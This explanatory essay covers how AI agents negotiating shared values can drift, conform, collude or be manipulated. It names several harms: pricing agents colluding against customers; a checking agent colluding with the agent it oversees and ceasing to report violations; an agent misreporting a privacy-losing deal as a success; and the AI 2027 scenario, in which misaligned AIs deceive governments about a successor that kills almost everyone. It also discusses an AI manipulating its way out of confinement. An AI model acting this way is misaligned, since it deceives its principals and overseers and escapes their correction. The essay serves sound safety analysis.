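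In a more realistic test, one agent planned opinion pieces, a second drafted them and a third revised them. The researchers told only the planner to hold a value, either national security or detachment from worldly concerns. The topics, such as remote work, had little to do with either value. On a scale from 1 to 7, the finished pieces scored 7.00 for national security and 6.89 for detachment, compared with 4.00 and 3.00 when the planner wasn't told to hold the value.

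The drafter and reviser may not have adopted the value, since their job was to develop the planner's outline. That may make little difference to a principal. If the hospital's agent works from a plan that the home-care company's agent wrote, the company's priorities can shape the result without changing the hospital agent's values.

### Does the change last?

Atif and colleagues looked for slower change in their survey-based personas. Each persona had about six conversations, on subjects such as water limits for farmers, and carried a summary of each one into the next. A judge model placed the personas on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. The table uses the stricter of two scoring rules.

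| Model | Showed assigned values in first two conversations | Drifted from that starting position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

The figures support the paper's title, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, but the method favours that conclusion. It counts any influence during the first two conversations as early failure, not drift. The later measurement covers a persona's whole history, including those two conversations, which dilutes any change that came afterwards. A persona that has already reverted to its model's usual outlook also has little of its own outlook left to lose.

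The prompts caused some of the early failures, in which personas didn't show their assigned values. When Atif and colleagues removed details such as age and occupation from 82 personas, the share showing their assigned values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Telling a persona to be persuasive raised the odds of failure three- to fivefold. A developer who tells an agent to win a negotiation might therefore weaken the values it is supposed to represent.

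*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) found much larger shifts in models without personas. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of the positions implied by its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9% and 40.0%, respectively. The questions were mostly two-sided, and models from different developers often disagreed on them, so a reversal was easier than on Atif and colleagues' broad scales.

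In a version where one model tried to persuade the other, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who asked an agent about its values after a few rounds and relied on the answer could miss the later change in its behaviour.

Some models also shifted when nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each question had no consistent effect, so Geng and colleagues think the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information in it. They may be right, but they chose which sentences to hide by how similar their meaning was to the question, so a general argument about liberty could affect a model's view of gun control without being hidden.

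### Could an observer tell persuasion from manipulation?

Suppose the home-care company's agent writes that nurses gave three patients the wrong dose last month because they couldn't see full records, and the hospital's agent then gives privacy less weight. This is persuasion with a good reason if the report is true and typical, but manipulation if the company made up the cases, and the transcript would be the same either way.

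Now suppose the company's agent writes that eleven other hospitals already share full records. The hospital's agent might conform for either of two reasons. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, where people follow others who may know better, from normative influence, where they go along to be accepted or avoid conflict. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) finds counterparts of both in language models. A model without a firm view tends to defer to others, especially apparent experts, and training can also make a model yield in order to please. The hospital's agent might be right to learn from the other hospitals if they are better informed, but it shouldn't decide that privacy matters less just to get along with the company's agent.

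Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation that would settle such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A popular version of the bypassing-reason account defines manipulation as hidden influence, but manipulative tactics such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious to their targets. Trickery usually requires an intention to mislead, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people generally think AI systems lack intentions, and that manipulation might emerge without anyone planning it. For a handshake, a more useful test is whether the agent would still have changed its values if it had known the relevant facts and been under no pressure.

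Experiments can answer part of that question. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave six models a preference for one of two fruits to display in a room and told them that others preferred the second fruit. Four of the six conformed more often when a single sentence changed the ballot from secret to public. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to that change, but it conformed much more often when the vote would count in its performance review. Four models also conformed more when they would keep working with the same people, as partners in a handshake often would.

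The models returned only a vote, so the transcript couldn't show why they had conformed. Asking them might not help. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) warns that a model's explanation for conforming probably reflects patterns in its training text, not its true motives.

Bito and colleagues also examined the activations of one model, Llama 3.1 70B. In its earlier layers, making the ballot public changed the activations in a different direction from telling the model that others had better information. This could mean that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms. But the two prompts contained different sentences, which could explain the result even if the mechanism is the same.

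An observer with only a transcript therefore often can't tell persuasion, conformity and manipulation apart. An observer who can also check the dosing records and rerun the conversation has a better chance. If the hospital's agent still gives way when its partner doesn't mention the eleven hospitals, peer pressure can't be the whole explanation. If it gives way only when its reply is public, the dosing errors probably didn't convince it.

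Such tests should try to add values as well as remove them. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), values were harder to change than opinions, intentions, beliefs or attitudes when other agents pushed a model from yes to no. The order reversed when they pushed it from no to yes. An agent that refuses to stop valuing privacy might still accept a new value that conflicts with it.

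### Many small concessions

Suppose the hospital wants its agent to weight privacy and care 80-20, while every partner the agent meets weights them 30-70. In each handshake, the agent moves 5% of the way towards its partner, and it starts the next one from wherever it ended up. After n handshakes, its privacy weight is

30 + 50 × 0.95ⁿ

| Handshakes | Privacy weight | Change in the latest handshake |
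|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – |
| 1 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 59.9 | −1.6 |
| 18 | 49.9 | −1.0 |
| 50 | 33.8 | −0.2 |

A limit of three points of change per handshake would allow every step. But by the 18th handshake, the agent puts care ahead of privacy, and by the 50th its values are almost the same as its partners'.

Partners can shift the agent without being hostile if they differ from the hospital in the same direction. Partners on both sides of 80 would roughly cancel out. A company could also shift the agent deliberately by sending it many partners under different names, each asking for very little.

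The calculation is a simple case of a consensus model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measured version of that model's averaging weight. Real agents may not follow the model so closely. The 5% is an assumption, and most of Atif and colleagues' personas changed little over about six conversations, even though they carried their memories forward.

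The simplest defence is to reset the agent after each task. If it always starts from 80, each handshake ends at 77.5 and the changes can't build up. The reset has to cover the agent's memory of the conversation as well as its weights, because Geng and colleagues found that text left in a model's context can shift its positions. But an agent that forgets everything can fall for the same trick every time. It could keep a factual record of which partners broke their promises, though a partner might try to influence what goes into the record.

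Partial resets are much weaker. If the agent moved 5% of the way back towards 80 after each handshake, its privacy weight would still fall to about 56.

Another defence is a fixed core of values that no handshake can change. With a minimum privacy weight of 70, the agent would reach the limit in its fifth handshake and stop there. The core could also include a rule against passing patient data to advertisers. A partner might then try to convince the agent that a "wellness sponsor" isn't an advertiser, which would change what the agent does without changing the rule's wording. The hospital could guard against this by regularly giving the agent the same test cases and comparing its decisions with the original ones.

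Checks on the weights should also compare them with the original declaration, not the previous handshake. A limit of five points on the total change would stop the agent at its third handshake. It would also block justified changes, so if the dosing errors turned out to be real, the hospital's staff would have to change the declaration.

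## Who has to consent to a merger, and who is left out?

The hospital's staff would have to approve such a change because the agent acts on the hospital's behalf. An agent may have the authority to make a deal but not to change the values it uses to judge deals. A collector's representative at an auction, for example, can decide how much to bid for a painting, but can't decide that the collector now prefers sculpture.

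Suppose a customer asks a purchasing agent to buy some boots and to protect the customer's privacy. A shop sells the boots for $95 and offers a discount for the customer's phone number, which is worth $25 to the shop in future sales. The agent guesses that keeping the number private is worth $5 to the customer. On those figures, Nash's rule sets the price at $80, and each side gains $10 compared with the ordinary sale. The agent reports a successful negotiation, but the customer would have paid $40 to keep the number private, so the $15 discount leaves the customer $25 worse off.

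The agent might have made this concession for a single purchase, or it might have agreed to a joint value set that puts low prices ahead of privacy. The second would be worse, because it would also affect later purchases. The customer didn't agree to the trade in either case, and returning the boots wouldn't make the number private again.

### Ask, restrict or report

One remedy is for the agent to ask its principal first. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's government agency IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, though Conventus Law classes it as non-binding guidance. The framework describes how one company, Dayos, sorts IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password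 resets, on its own. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. A change to an agent's values seems to belong in that last group, since it could affect everything the agent does afterwards.

People who receive too many requests may start approving them without thinking. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. What triggers a request also matters. Mnemom's example card requires the agent to ask about purchases above 100, so the agent could buy the $80 boots without asking, no matter what data it gave away.

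*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) proposes that a person sign a mandate in advance, listing what an agent may do, which personal details it may and may not disclose, and when the permission expires. In one example, the agent may disclose a name and nationality but not an email address or telephone number. An agent that delegates part of the job can pass on only the same permissions or narrower ones, and nobody can widen a mandate during a session. The protocol forbids language models from authorising disclosures, so a shop couldn't get a customer's number from the protocol by persuading the model. This protection would fail if the model had already seen the number elsewhere, such as in a chat with the customer.

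A mandate offers less protection once the other side has the data. The principal can specify that the recipient must not keep a detail, but without special hardware this is only a contractual promise. The draft is inconsistent about what should happen without that hardware. One passage forbids the agent to disclose the detail, while another lets software that doesn't support the hardware proceed if it makes the problem visible to the principal.

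Fixed limits can also block good deals. A customer who would give out a phone number for $50 off cannot express that in PAP's lists of permitted and prohibited details.

PAP would make a full merger difficult. Each mandate names one principal, and every mandate derived from it must name the same one, so a successor agent serving two principals would need separate permission from each. Mandates also lapse unless someone renews them, since "continuation requires active consent", as Baur Software puts it. Alexander's AIs, by contrast, hand over to a successor permanently. But PAP is far from an accepted standard. Baur submitted it as an individual draft that expires on 31 December 2026, and a separate draft, *Agent Principal Binding* (Bu, 2026), covers a related topic.

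People can also inspect what their agents did. In *The VCP Credo*, Watson (2026) objects to agents that make trade-offs out of sight and report only that they have finished. PAP's receipts, which both agents sign, list the types of data disclosed but not the data itself. A receipt showing that a telephone number was disclosed would alert the customer to the problem, although the shop would already have the number. Watson adds that many preferences emerge only in context, which is a reason not to rely on a mandate alone.

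A customer could combine all three remedies. The mandate could withhold the phone number by default, the agent could ask the customer for permission to share it if no shop would sell without it, and the receipt could show what the agent disclosed. But these remedies protect only the principal. If the hospital and the home-care company both approve a plan to share patients' full records, their agents have their principals' consent, even if nobody has asked the patients.

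### Good for both parties, bad for everyone else

A joint value set can be Pareto optimal for the parties that negotiate it and still harm everyone else. Suppose two shops pay $60 for each pair of boots, and competition keeps the retail price at $65. At that price 110 customers buy a pair, and each $1 increase drives away two of them. The shops make a combined profit of $550. If their pricing agents adopt total profit as a shared goal, they will charge $90, sell 60 pairs and make $1,800.

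No other price gives the shops more to share, so the deal is Pareto optimal for them. But the 60 remaining customers each pay $25 more, and the 50 who stop buying each lose $12.50 in value on average. Customers lose $2,125 in total, while the shops gain $1,250.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" to mean cooperation where people don't want it, as in competitive markets. It distinguishes collusion from miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A value handshake is meant to prevent conflict, and the one between the shops does so perfectly. Better handshakes could therefore reduce the risk of conflict but increase the risk of collusion.

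According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026), collusion is stable only if the participants can detect and punish cheating, and it thrives when outside monitoring is weak. Readable source code, shared logs and enforceable contracts would help a cartel of AI agents police itself. The agents might not even need to communicate. IMDA warns that pricing agents from different companies could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without any instruction to collude.

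A ban on all cooperation between competitors' agents would also prevent useful agreements. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem. For example, if two delivery companies' agents exchange their planned routes, they might be avoiding traffic jams or dividing up customers, and their messages could look the same in either case.

Agents can also collude against the people who oversee them. Suppose the hospital has a second agent check that the first one sends only permitted records. If the two adopted a joint goal of discharging patients quickly, the second might stop reporting violations. Hammond and colleagues list this risk too. They also warn that groups of agents could develop goals that no individual member has, so testing each agent separately might not reveal the danger.

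IMDA notes that testing is harder when agents belong to different organisations, especially if one can't examine the inner workings of the other's system. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a Cooperative AI Foundation memo based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, argues that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for risks that arise from a whole system of agents.

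### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a secret agreement between AIs on a much larger scale. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, each country's leading AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. In 2029 the two AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want America, China and everyone else to flourish. Both countries make the switch under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 is really a compromise between the two AIs' own values, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

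Both governments consented to this merger based on a false description of it. Monitors could check which model the chips were running, but only the AIs that designed the model understood what it valued.

In the other ending, the United States slows down and builds an aligned AI called Safer-4. China's AI, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of outer space. Consensus-1's main task in this version is to enforce the agreement, so the deal is closer to a partition than a merger. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up from early 2026, an aligned American AI called Elara-3 strikes a similar deal with two misaligned AIs.

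| Scenario | Who negotiates | What people know | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two misaligned AIs | Both governments think the successor will serve everyone | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One aligned AI and one misaligned AI | The White House knows the real terms, while China and the public know only a decoy treaty | The American side gets most of space, and China's government falls |
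| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | One aligned AI and two misaligned AIs | Only top US officials know how the AIs will divide space | The United States and its allies get 25% of space |

Very few people consent even in the better endings. A committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials controls Safer-4 and makes decisions that affect the whole world.

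Caring about humans also weakens an AI's bargaining position. Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war, but Elara-3 accepts a quarter of space because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and because it is risk-averse, like the people it represents. The misaligned AIs know this and ask for more than their strength justifies.

Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* calls the deal between the two AIs in the race ending implausible because their power is unequal and negotiating would be difficult. Unequal power need not prevent a deal, since the weaker AI can accept a smaller share. The difficulty of negotiating is a stronger objection, because the AIs would need a private channel between two rival security systems, and both would have to check the successor's design without alerting anyone.

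### Would humanity keep a share?

AISafety.info hopes that a human-aligned AI would bargain for humanity. This assumes that someone builds one in time, that it is strong enough that the other AIs will bargain with it, and that those AIs keep their promises. The first assumption is probably the weakest, because an aligned AI that arrives after the others have divided everything would have little bargaining power.

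The value of such a bargain also depends on what people want. A quarter of space would be ample for everyone alive today, but losing the other three-quarters would be a disaster for someone who wants the universe to contain as many good lives as possible.

Some people hope that the mere possibility of an aligned AI would be enough to protect humans. An unaligned AI might spare them in case it is in a simulation whose creators reward mercy, or because aligned AIs elsewhere in a larger universe would give it something in return. This hope draws on decision theories in which an agent considers that others may predict its choice. Two such agents can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if each one's choice depends on the other's. Some people therefore expect a superintelligence that follows such a theory to leave humanity at least a few stars.

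The AI researcher Nate Soares disagrees, arguing that these agents cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. Such an agent would normally defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock can't respond to the agent's choice. Humans can do better than the rock only if their treatment of an AI depends on what that particular AI will do later.

Suppose humans have locked up a paperclip AI and offer to release it in return for half the universe. Once released, the AI would get half by keeping its promise and everything by breaking it. Keeping the promise is therefore better for the AI only if humans are more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep it as an otherwise similar AI that would break it. Like Yudkowsky, Soares doubts that humans could understand an AI's mind well enough to tell the two apart. He also expects a superintelligence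 to manipulate its way out instead of bargaining.

Soares adds that anyone who could verify such a promise could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the bargain. This is the weakest step in his argument, and he presents it partly as a guess. Checking that an AI will leave the solar system alone might be much easier than building one that wants everything humans want. Soares would reply that even a simple promise has to be defined exactly in the AI's own concepts, and that humans would have to confirm that no hidden part of the AI's mind could later overrule the promise.

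Soares also considers a plan in which humans use their half of the universe to simulate the AI many times and reward it for mercy. If the reward is 1% of the universe, an AI that gives up half ends up with 51%, while one that betrays the humans keeps 100%.

A request to spare one star system is harder to dismiss, because that is roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach and even a tiny chance of a large reward could justify giving it up. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become certain enough that no reward depended on its choice. That would take about as much evidence as correctly predicting 80 coin tosses in a row. He may be right, but his conclusion now depends on the AI becoming extremely certain about who might be watching. It also depends on how much the AI wants the last star, since an AI with steeply diminishing returns would give it up for a much smaller chance of a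 reward.

Distant benefactors would have to offer the AI more than it could gain by using the star. Soares thinks they could help more people with the same resources in places where aligned AIs are already in charge. But he grants that friendly aliens might buy stored scans of human brains from an AI that had killed everyone. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1's robots scan their victims' brains and store the scans for possible study or revival.
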